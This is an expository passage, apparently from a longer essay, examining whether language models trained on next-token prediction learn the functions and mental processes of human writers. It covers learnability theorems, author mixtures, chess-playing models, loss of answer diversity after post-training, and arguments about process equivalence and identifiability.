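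Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to other tasks. The mathematics is not specific to human behaviour, so one could substitute ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and conclude that no feasible method can learn to classify them. Neural networks have done so successfully since 2012. The same argument would "prove" that no feasible method can learn to tell dark images from bright ones, which only requires averaging each image's brightness and comparing the result with a threshold.

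One possible defence of the proof is that it covers only distributions that a fast process can sample from, and human behaviour presumably has such a distribution. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues consider this restriction important. But it still allows data in which people mostly utter random strings, or in which every reply is a scrambled code of the question. Human behaviour has far more structure than that. For example, chess players mostly follow the rules of chess, and writers mostly follow the grammar of their language.

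Van Rooij and colleagues also describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Dr Ingenia has cleaner data and an easier goal than any real engineer. These idealisations make the task easier, but replacing human behaviour with arbitrary data makes it harder, and nobody has shown that the first effect is larger.

Human behaviour might still include something unlearnable, because people can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms produce output that no feasible method can learn to predict from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that this supports the conclusion. People have limited working memory and usually carry out complicated procedures on paper, and if the training data include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key of a code, training is bound to fail, but this is uninteresting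 because another person without the key would fail too.

This reply doesn't show that a network can learn to behave like a person, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. The theorem is also still a good objection to one version of premise 3, which says that training will find the writer's function because it can find any function. The parity example already showed that training can't find every function, so whether it finds the writer's depends on what that function is like.

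### Learning when conditions change

Some theorems do give guarantees about new data. Ghosh, Bose and Das (2025) proved in *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* that as the training data grow, the transformer that fits them best approaches the best possible predictor. The bound on the error shrinks slowly, as t^(−1/2d), where t measures the amount of data and d is how many numbers represent each token. With ten numbers per token, halving the bound takes about a million times as much data, and large models use thousands of numbers per token. The proof also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network and that all the data come independently from one fixed distribution.

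Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible and that human behaviour never comes from one fixed distribution. They answer appeals to the universal approximation theorem by pointing out three restrictions on it. The theorem doesn't establish that training will find the right parameters. It covers only fixed functions on compact domains, while living things face open and shifting conditions. It also assumes that a stable target function exists.

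The first restriction is correct and important. Texts of limited length already meet the compact domain requirement. The lack of a stable target is a real difficulty, because the most likely word after "The president is called" changes over time.

Landgrebe and Smith support this with the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history matches the average over many parallel histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The two factors average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd grows by 5 percent a round. But a single player who wins half the time multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5 percent a round. If each player starts with $100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about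 $13,150, because a few players win enormous amounts, while the median player has about 52 cents.

They argue that if human behaviour is non-ergodic, the data a model is used on will differ from its training data, and a low training error "provides no guarantee as to future performance". They conclude that no machine can learn human intelligence because nobody can adequately sample it.

The gamble itself doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A model trained on records of many players could easily learn that the next round multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, and could then predict both the crowd's average and the typical player's ruin. The gamble only shows that one average can't be inferred from the other. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is simpler than real complex systems, which they believe lack such regular patterns. But then their argument depends on those patterns being absent,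 which non-ergodicity alone doesn't show.

Non-ergodicity also does not always prevent prediction within a single history. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent of the time, and someone draws one and keeps flipping it. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, while the average over many such draws is 0.5. But after nine heads in ten flips, the odds are about 43 million to one that it is the first coin. A language model can likewise adjust its predictions to the text it has already read.

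The remaining changes are those that nothing in the training data or the preceding text reveals. The guarantee doesn't cover them, but that doesn't prove a model will fail when they occur. People also have no guarantee when they move to a new country or start a new job, and most of them cope. Landgrebe and Smith agree that brains respond well to non-ergodic conditions. To conclude that machines can't, they need their further claim that no mathematical model, including one produced by training, can capture what brains do. The argument from ergodicity doesn't establish that claim.

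They also predict that, on continually renewed tests, machines will be unable to cope with token sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost every passage of more than a few dozen words is new, and models can cope with such passages. A more charitable reading is that models will fail on unfamiliar kinds of problem, but the Llama 4 model in Lewandowski and colleagues' 2026 experiment correctly followed the rules of an artificial symbol system that people hardly ever write in.

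Landgrebe and Smith cite evidence from programming tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems, after finding flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it audited and signs that models had seen some solutions in training. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code, leading models solved about 23 percent of the problems when the test came out in 2025, compared with more than 70 percent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of the gap reflects harder problems and that flawed tests don't prove their thesis. The audit is a good reason to distrust the older scores, but a model that solves 23 percent of hard problems on unfamiliar code can handle some new material.

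### Why learning succeeds so often

Gradient descent can fail badly, but it succeeds on text and images partly because these data have the right kind of structure. Edges make up shapes and shapes make up objects, so a network that detects edges has already made progress towards recognising a cat. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues, whose work Furman and colleagues discuss, have studied which functions let a network build on what it has already learned. Roughly, a function is easier to learn when its parts form a staircase, where each new part adds only a little to what the network has already found, whereas parity over many bits has no easy first part to learn.

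The rest of the explanation is inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Neural networks often favour simple functions, at least early in training. In 2019 Dimitris Kalimeris and colleagues found that image classifiers initially learned little more than a linear rule could capture, and learned more complicated functions later. Mathematicians can describe a similar process exactly in deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later.

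A bias towards simplicity helps on new data because a simple rule that fits many examples is less likely to fit them by accident. But what counts as simple depends on the network and the data. The transformers in Ahuja's experiment learned to make the verb agree with its subject, although making it agree with the nearest noun might look simpler to a person. The simplest function for a network need not resemble a writer's mental process. The bias is therefore a much stronger reason to expect a trained network to generalise than to expect it to generalise as people do.

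Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts arguments for scepticism about language models by the alleged limitation they are based on. Human-level language might be impossible to compute, or might require an infeasible amount of computation. It might be feasible to compute but not to learn from the available data. The models might be unable to represent it, or producing language might not be a computational process at all. Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of the arguments are really about learnability.

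Yann LeCun holds that human-level language requires a model of the world and that language models lack one. Since large enough networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, including world models, Guerzhoy takes the real question to be whether a network can learn one from text. On this reading, Noam Chomsky's remark that children acquire language from tiny amounts of data is also a claim about learnability. So is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 prediction that no model trained only on text would complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, which GPT-3 soon refuted.

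The finding partly reflects how Guerzhoy sorts the arguments. When a sceptic denies that language models contain some mechanism, Guerzhoy by default treats this as a claim about learning, because of the universal approximation theorems. This default is reasonable, and it means that experiments can help settle many of these disputes. But better training results would not answer a sceptic who objects to premise 4 because they think producing the right words is the wrong kind of evidence for a mind.

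## Whether next-token training produces an average of writers

Suppose a large enough network, trained on an unlimited supply of human text, learns the function that minimizes the loss. Premise 3 assumes that this is the function a human writer computes. But the text comes from millions of writers, and a common objection is that the network can learn only their average, which resembles none of them. Whether this objection is right depends on what the training averages.

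### The target of the loss

Let p(t) be the true probability that token t comes next after a given text, and let q(t) be the probability that the model gives it. The probabilities p(t) make up the target distribution. The penalty for each token is −log q(t), so the average penalty, known as the cross-entropy, is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(t) log q(t)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding and subtracting Σ p(t) log p(t) splits this into two parts:

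H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the target, −Σ p(t) log p(t). It measures how unpredictable people's writing is, and no model can reduce it. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)). It is zero when the model's probabilities equal the target's and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the target exactly.

Suppose again that seven in ten people end the umbrella sentence with "rain" and the rest with "snow". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61. If it gives "rain" 0.9 and "snow" 0.1, the penalty rises to 0.76, although "rain" is still the best single guess. A model that gave "snow" no probability would get an infinite penalty the first time someone wrote it.

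Other loss functions do produce compromises. Suppose a network must predict a single number, the data contain 0 and 10 equally often, and the penalty is the square of the error. Its best answer is 5, even though 5 never appears in the data, because the average penalty is 25, compared with 50 for answering 0 or 10. A language model trained on the same data learns to give "0" and "10" a probability of 0.5 each and "5" a probability of zero.

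### A mixture of writers

When the text comes from many authors, the target is a mixture, a distribution formed by weighting the distributions of several sources:

p(next | text) = Σ p(author | text) × p(next | text, author)

The sum runs over all authors. The first factor is the probability that a particular author wrote the text so far, and the second is the probability that this author would write a given token next.

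Suppose half the writers are British and always write "colour", while the others always write "color". The British writers spell "organise" with an s 90 percent of the time, and the others do so 5 percent of the time. Before any clue to the author's nationality, the target gives "colour" a probability of 0.5. After "organise", the probability that the author is British is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

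so the probability of "colour" also rises to about 0.95. After "organize" it falls to about 0.1.

A truly average writer, who chose each spelling independently at the rate of the whole population, would combine "organise" with "color" in about 24 percent of texts, compared with only 2.5 percent in the mixture. The model averages the writers' probabilities, giving more weight to writers who are more likely to have written the text so far, but it doesn't average their texts. Sampling a whole text from a perfect model is statistically equivalent to picking one of the writers at random and having that person write all of it.

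Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, tested two older models for this kind of consistency. In sentences such as "My preferred words are flavour, harbour, and tree", they compared the probabilities of the British and American spellings of the second listed word. Google's T5 gave the British spelling an average probability of 0.61 when the first word was British and 0.14 when it was American. The corresponding shares in its training text were 0.62 and 0.09. When ten neutral words separated the pair, T5's figure after a British spelling fell to 0.52, while the share in the training text was 0.73. The comparison is rough, because the test sentences were lists of words and the training text was ordinary web pages, but T5 apparently made too little use of the first spelling at a distance where it still helped predict how the author would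 spell the second word. GPT-2's results were similar.

The web pages themselves were mostly consistent, although about 11 percent of the word pairs in T5's training text mixed American and British spelling. On Wikipedia, where many people edit the same article, about 15 percent did. One version of its article on air locks contained both "vapor" and "vapour" because editors had added them years apart. The "author" in the formula may be several people, or one person quoting another.

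### An encyclopedia that contradicts itself

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested whether a network would also separate authors by what they believe, a less superficial trait than spelling. The experiment used an artificial encyclopedia of simple statements like "cats are mammals". Type A authors believed one set of statements, type B authors believed a different set, and type O authors believed everything in both sets, including statements that contradicted each other. Each type wrote roughly a third of the articles.

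Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labels for the author's type, and trained a small network on them. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Of the articles the trained network produced, 31 percent were consistent with an A author, 33 percent with a B author and 36 percent only with an O author, close to the original proportions. A network that had learned an average of the three types would have mixed A's and B's statements in almost every article, so nearly all would have fit only an O author.

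The network's internal state also revealed the author's type, which a linear classifier identified from the state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy on new articles. To test whether this information affected what the network wrote, Andreas started it in the average state it had reached on A authors' articles. It then produced A-type text 89 percent of the time and O-type text the rest of the time.

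This result is good evidence against the claim that next-token training can only blend its sources. But the author's type was almost the only pattern in the encyclopedia, so learning it was the main way to reduce the loss. Real authors differ in many ways, and many of those differences change only a few words. Andreas acknowledges that real models infer their authors less cleanly, and gives an example in which a version of GPT-3 continued "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" with the explanation that she always made it for the narrator in childhood. Andreas also extends the account to real writers' beliefs, desires and intentions, but an experiment with three types of author can't establish that larger claim.

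On this account, the question of what a language model believes about a disputed statement may have no answer. The trained network could write as an A author or a B author, but its articles as a whole didn't express a coherent set of beliefs.

### Longer stretches of text

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved that, under certain assumptions, small errors in predicting single tokens don't add up to make a model with a low loss produce paragraphs that nobody would write. They consider tests for telling the model's text from the training text. Each test is a small program that reads a text up to some point, plus the next k tokens, and outputs 1 or 0. For example, it might output 1 when those k tokens contain a grammatical error or a mistake in arithmetic. If it outputs 1 for 30 percent of the model's continuations and 10 percent of real ones,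 it has an advantage of 0.2.

The proof turns any successful test into a better model. It starts from the model's probabilities for every possible k-token continuation, lowers the probability of those the test flags, and rescales the rest. If the test's advantage is α, this correction can reduce the average loss per token by at least α²/4k. A slightly larger network can contain a copy of the test and make the correction itself. So if the best network of the larger size is hardly better than the best of the smaller size, no such test exists.

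With k = 10 and an advantage of 0.1, the critical reduction in loss is 0.00025. If enlarging the network lowers the loss by less than that, no test up to the chosen size that reads ten tokens at a time can have an advantage above 0.1. Minimising the loss limits the advantage of all these tests at once, so nobody needs to know what they are. The required network size doesn't depend on the length of the documents.

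The theorem covers recurrent networks, the broad family that includes LSTMs, but not transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. The bound on the network's running time grows exponentially with k, so the guarantee is much less practical for a page than for a phrase. Still, the theorem is a good argument against the idea that a model trained on single tokens must be short-sighted.

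Cao and Vempala also describe a case in which predicting a text is much harder than writing it. To write a true sentence that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", a person can choose the primes first and then multiply them. A model that predicts from left to right gets the product first and must factor it, and nobody knows a fast way to factor large enough numbers on an ordinary computer. The finished sentence doesn't record the order in which the writer worked, or any drafts and deletions. To predict it well, a model would need a different and harder procedure than the writer's.

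### What the writer knew

The prime numbers are an example of something the writer knew and the text had not yet revealed. The mixture formula also covers cases like this. Let z stand for everything that the writer saw, felt, remembered or intended but did not write:

p(next | text) = Σ p(z | text) × p(next | text, z)

A diarist who has just seen a dark sky will almost certainly write "rain" after "it looked like", while one writing on a freezing morning will almost certainly write "snow". The target gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 because it sums over all such mornings, although that number may not describe any writer on any one morning. The target is therefore a sum over the writers' situations rather than any single person's function.

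Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, combines universal approximation with a theorem about training to show that a model's distribution approaches the true distribution of text as the number of independent examples grows without limit. This requires that the network is large enough and that training finds the parameters that make the data most probable. These conditions are about the best case for premises 2 and 3 together, and even under them the network learns a distribution of text summed over the writers' hidden intentions.

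Jiang argues that the sum often makes little difference, because language exists to communicate and a useful message leaves little doubt about the writer's intention. If a prompt leaves a doubt of ε about that intention, a perfect model's probability for any reply is within ε of the reply's probability given the true intention. In the spelling example, a writer who uses "organise" has about a 0.05 chance of not being British, and the model's probability for "colour" is about 0.05 below a British writer's.

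The argument works well for the message a writer intends, but less well for the rest of the writer's situation. The unfinished sentence "I took an umbrella because it looked like" makes the message clear without specifying what the sky looked like.

Summing over hidden facts can also mislead a model about its own text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model plays the game itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although its real chance is one half.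 It makes this mistake because in the records, opening a box was proof that the prize was there.

A perfect model of restaurant reviews would have the same problem. Its reviews would mention tacos as often as real ones do, and no statistical test on the texts could distinguish the two. But a real reviewer mentions tacos after seeing the menu, whereas the model mentions them because reviewers often do. It would then continue as though someone had seen the menu. Ortega and colleagues show that the error disappears if the model treats its own choices as actions instead of as evidence about the world. It also disappears if the text already contains the relevant facts, for example because someone has pasted in the menu.

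### Playing better than the players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to test whether a model trained to imitate its sources can surpass them. They trained transformers of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300 and a third on games by players up to 1500. They never gave the models the rules or a picture of the board.

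The results depend on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before a program samples from them. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are, and near 0 the program almost always picks the most probable option. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to face every position, a perfect model at temperature 1 can't outperform the best player it learned from. Its move probabilities are the average of the players', so its expected result is the average of theirs.

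Lowering the temperature can make a model play better than any of the players it learned from. Suppose three players face the same three positions, and each misses the best move in a different one. A model that samples from the mixture of their moves finds the best move two-thirds of the time, as each player does. But in every position, two of the three players choose the best move, so a model that always picks the most probable move always finds it.

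In the experiment, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. Sampling at a low temperature made the first model choose the best move, as judged by the chess program Stockfish, 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent. Much of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions. The third model did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the better players' moves varied less, which left fewer individual mistakes for the vote to cancel. Measurements of the training games support this explanation.

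The stronger player is a consensus that matches no individual in the data, so its skill isn't evidence that the network copied one person's thinking. Voting also doesn't produce ideas that none of the players had. It removes the mistakes that players make separately but keeps the ones most of them share.

### The sameness of answers

Consensus can be a disadvantage in open-ended writing. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 language models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that another network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. A similarity near 1 means that two texts are almost the same. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. For answers from different models,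 the averages were between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the baseline for these figures was too low. The original study used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and these have a similarity of about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Using the original answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 percent of them exceed 0.8. Shared topic and format therefore explain much of the effect but not all of it, since the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

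Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent included a river. They had no human figure to compare this with, and people have likened time to a river since antiquity. They tried to collect human answers from paid online workers but did not use them, suspecting that language models had written most of them.

A model that reproduced the distribution of human answers would repeat itself exactly as often as people repeat one another. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures this repetition with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. If 80 percent of people compare time to a river and the rest to a thief, the collision probability is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The paper proves that the model's collision probability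 can differ from people's by at most the square root of KL(p‖q), the divergence between the distribution of people's answers, p, and the model's, q. With a divergence of 0.01, the model's collision probability could be at most 0.78. The difference must disappear as the loss approaches its minimum.

On survey questions, three of four small chatbot models typically had collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human respondents. After further next-token training on people's answers, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models began with less variety than human programmers and some with more, and training moved both groups towards the human level. Next-token prediction therefore does not inevitably produce a lack of variety, which can result from too little training on the relevant people, a low temperature or post-training.

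### How post-training changes the target

Post-training often begins with more next-token prediction on new text. The loss function is the same, but the model now learns to match the distribution of the new text, which may not be human writing. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied this process in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released versions from every stage. At this stage, one version, Think, was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other language models. Averaged over 15 tasks, its answers then varied 62 percent less in meaning than the base model's. A second version, Instruct, was trained on text from a wider range of sources, and its answers varied 38 percent less than the base model's after the same stage, although they lost more variety later.

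The final Think and Instruct models kept 38 and 34 percent of the base model's variety. Models trained only on rewards, without the imitation stage, kept 93 percent. Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, which can differ in more ways than right ones. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers on one set of programming problems, 38 percent of the reduction remained. An automated judge rated the final models' stories higher than the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, even though the final models' stories were much more alike.

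Reward training changes the target in another way. In a common version, the developers look for the distribution q that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model's distribution p₀:

average reward − β KL(q‖p₀)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof of the solution. The whole expression equals a constant minus β KL(q‖q*), where

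q*(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) × exp(reward(answer)/β)

Since a divergence is never negative, the best choice is q = q*. The new target is the old one with the probability of each answer multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with that answer's reward.

Suppose a base model compares time to a river half the time and to a thief half the time, and the river comparison earns one more point of reward. With β at 0.5, the river's share rises to 88 percent, and with β at 0.25 it rises to 98 percent. A slight preference among the raters can remove most of the variety that the base model learned from people. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. Some developers leave the penalty out, as the developers of Olmo 3 did when they trained Think on rewards.

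*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models came much closer to choosing each number equally often. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own version chose it most of the time. People also tend to say 7 when asked for a random number, and it was already the base models' most common answer, so post-training seems to have exaggerated a mild human habit.

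Later models show the same problem in a more extreme form. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when post-trained models had to choose evenly among several options, they gave the same one more than 94 percent of the time. As the title indicates, such models can state the correct probabilities, but their answers don't follow them.

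## Why the same outputs can come from different processes

Even if a network reproduced the target distribution exactly, the popular argument would still need premise 4 to infer the process from the function. For example, suppose three pupils find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them in turn, which takes 99 additions. Another uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 and calculates 100 × 101 / 2. The third looks up the answer in a printed table. All three write 5,050. They compute the same function, which pairs each n with the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, but they use different processes.

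The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing such a system. The computational level covers which function the system computes. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes and how it represents the numbers. The implementational level covers the physical machinery, such as neurons, a silicon chip, or pencil and paper. The pupils compute the same function with different algorithms. A calculator programmed with the formula would use the second pupil's algorithm on different machinery.

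In 1984 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm built from the same basic operations. Two pupils who both use the formula might not be strongly equivalent, because one might multiply in a single step and the other by repeated addition. Premise 3 is at most a claim that a network and a writer are weakly equivalent, but premise 4 relies on treating this as strong equivalence.

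### A machine that converses by lookup

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block used a thought experiment to show that very different processes can produce the same conversation. Programmers list every sensible conversation below a certain length, with the replies that Block's aunt Bertha might give. A machine finds the conversation so far in the list and prints the next reply. It talks just as Bertha would, but only by matching strings of letters.

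Block's machine shows that conversing like a person does not logically guarantee thinking like one, so premise 4 can't be true by definition alone. The example doesn't show that language models work by lookup, because nobody could build the machine, for the same reason that nobody could build a table of all ten-token contexts.

Some critics propose that models use a looser kind of lookup. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates this with a translation program that stores the French for "cat" and "kitten", along with the letter pairs in each English word. The program has never seen "kitty", but "kitty" shares the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the program answers "chaton". Yetman considers comparing features of the input with stored features a simple way of using representations, rather than an alternative to using them. If so, lookup and thought-like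 processing are not sharply separate, and a real model could fall anywhere between Block's machine and Bertha.

### What a test of outputs leaves open

Matching outputs on the tested inputs doesn't even guarantee matching outputs elsewhere. Consider the expression

n(n + 1)/2 + (n − 1)(n − 2) … (n − 100)

For every whole number from 1 to 100, one of the brackets in the long product is zero, so the expression gives the correct sum. At 101, the correct sum is 5,151, and the expression exceeds it by a number with 158 digits.

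If a system makes no errors on 300 inputs drawn at random, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that it errs on fewer than 1 percent of inputs drawn in the same way. The tester can't infer from this how the system performs on inputs drawn in some other way, or what steps it uses to produce its outputs.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes networks that take a pixel's position as input and output its colour, so a single picture shows a network's response to every input. One picture is a symmetrical skull. A network can draw it by representing the symmetry once and using it for both sides. Networks that learn the picture by conventional gradient descent usually end up with two separate but entangled pathways for the two sides. Both kinds of network can draw the same picture, but they can be told apart by changing their weights slightly, because the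 skull then distorts in different ways.

### How similar two processes must be

Pylyshyn's standard may be too strict to be useful. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) point out that a transformer trained on text is unlikely to use the same algorithm as a brain, and they see no reason why it should. Requiring identical algorithms and basic operations would in practice rule out any machine, whatever it did. They rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence" and use "strong equivalence" for a standard between hard and weak equivalence.

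Richardson and colleagues call two systems strongly equivalent to the extent that they share seven features of intelligent activity, even if they implement them differently. A system with these features makes attempts and revises them, returns to the work over time, tolerates uncertainty, and responds when its material resists. It also judges which problems are worth pursuing, is accountable to other people, and is changed by the work. By this measure, they rate even Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, as at most weakly equivalent to people.

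The objection to Pylyshyn's standard is reasonable, and it applies to people as well as machines. One person might multiply 18 by 5 by calculating 9 × 10, and another by adding 50 and 40. They use different algorithms, but both are doing human mental arithmetic.

But the seven features are a doubtful replacement, at least for the question about writing. They fit long projects such as a painting or a proof. A diarist who writes "I took an umbrella because it looked like rain" in five seconds doesn't revise anything or answer to anyone, yet a mental process still produced the sentence. The features are also general. Richardson and colleagues find the same cycle of trial and revision in honeybee swarms choosing a nest site, so a system could have much of that cycle without thinking anything like a writer.

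Premise 4 needs a stated level of detail for the mental process. In a coarse description, the diarist saw the sky, came to expect rain, wanted to explain the umbrella and chose words to do so. A network would share this much of the process if it had internal states that played those roles and influenced one another in the same way, whatever arithmetic produced them. A fine description includes which words came to mind first and how long each one took. A network might match the coarse description but not the fine one, and the popular argument is ambiguous between the two.

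### What unlimited text could settle

A process is identifiable if unlimited data would rule out every other process that could have produced the same data. Suppose one diarist looks outside each morning and writes "rain" if the sky is dark, which happens at random on seven mornings in ten, and "snow" otherwise. Another spins a wheel that lands on "rain" seven times in ten and "snow" the rest. If the diaries contain nothing else, no number of pages would show which diarist looked outside. Recording more detail, such as wet shoes later in the day, wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a more elaborate set of wheels could also reproduce the link between rain and wet shoes.

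Text alone therefore can't identify the whole process behind it. Mathematicians have had more success with a narrower question, which is how far the right probabilities determine the numbers inside a network. A language model converts the preceding text into a list of numbers, f(text), called its representation. Each token y in the vocabulary has a list of weights, g(y), and the model computes

P(y | text) ∝ exp(f(text) · g(y))

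The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the representation is (2, 3) and a token's weights are (1, 1), the score is 5. Doubling the first number in every representation and halving the first weight of every token gives (4, 3) and (0.5, 1), and the score is still 5. Hong (2026) proves more generally, in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, that any invertible transformation of the representation leaves the probabilities unchanged if the weights change to compensate. The individual numbers therefore have no fixed meaning, much as the number for a temperature depends on whether it is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

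Hong also shows that a perfect predictor can carry internal numbers that drift at random without affecting any of its predicted probabilities. If a system runs for several steps on its own internal state without writing any tokens, the error in predicting that state can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Neither the drift nor this error would show up in the next-token loss.

If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every text and every token, and their vectors are varied enough to use every direction in the representation, then one model's representations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) restate this theorem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* and note that models such as GPT-2 easily have enough variety because they have about 50,000 tokens and far fewer numbers per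 representation. But the theorem covers only the final representation, which two networks could reach by different steps.

The theorem also requires the two models' probabilities to be exactly equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear transformation connects their representations. Their construction arranges the tokens differently in the two models, then moves the probability of the same predictions towards 1 in both, until the different arrangements hardly affect the output. They also trained networks to classify small photographs, and some with similar accuracy had very different representations. The next word in human writing is often uncertain, so the construction doesn't transfer directly to language models. But even a nearly perfect loss doesn't guarantee that two models represent text similarly, let alone that a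 model and a writer do.

The most encouraging result for premise 4 is about latent variables. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts, such as a topic or a mood, generate both the preceding text and the next token. They prove that a model trained on next-token prediction then learns

f(text) ≈ A · [log P(concepts | text)] + b

The brackets contain the log probability of each possible combination of concepts, given the text, and A and b are constants. If the text so far makes it 90 percent likely that the writer expects rain and 10 percent likely that they expect snow, the representation reflects those odds, even though nobody labelled any sentence with what its writer expected.

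The proof assumes that the concepts are discrete, that the text almost determines which ones were present, that each token shifts the odds only slightly, and that training reaches the true probabilities. It also assumes that once the concepts are given, the preceding text doesn't further help predict the next token, so the "concepts" have to include everything relevant about grammar and wording as well as the writer's state of mind. Another problem is that twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, while a representation has a few thousand numbers, so A has to compress them. Liu and colleagues report that tests on simulated data and on three families of language models were consistent with the theorem.

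Even if all the theorem's assumptions hold, the model learns to infer the writer's state of mind from the text, as a good reader does. The writer produced the text from that state, and the theorem doesn't establish that the model goes through the same process.

### Whether hard tasks force similar solutions

According to the contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions. If writing like a person is hard enough, a network that can do it may have to work the way people do.

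A function alone doesn't determine which algorithm computes it. For example, at least three algorithms compute the sum from 1 to n. Limited resources rule out some algorithms when the function is hard. A lookup table for every n up to a trillion needs a trillion rows, while the formula fits on one line. This is why the principle compares networks of a fixed size.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of it. They measure a task's difficulty by how many of a layer's nonlinear units any successful network has to use. If two networks have no redundant units and a linear transformation converts the final layer of one into that of the other, then, except in vanishingly rare cases, their individual units also match in the earlier layers, one layer at a time back to the first. They call this "zippering". For transformers, they find matching units inside the attention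 and feed-forward parts, but the stream of numbers that passes between layers matches only up to a linear transformation.

This conclusion is much stronger than the identifiability results because it covers intermediate steps. It also depends on the networks being minimal, and large language models probably aren't, since engineers can often delete many of their weights with little effect. Yamins and Nayebi argue that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable, but they leave for future work whether brains are minimal and whether learning avoids the rare exceptions.

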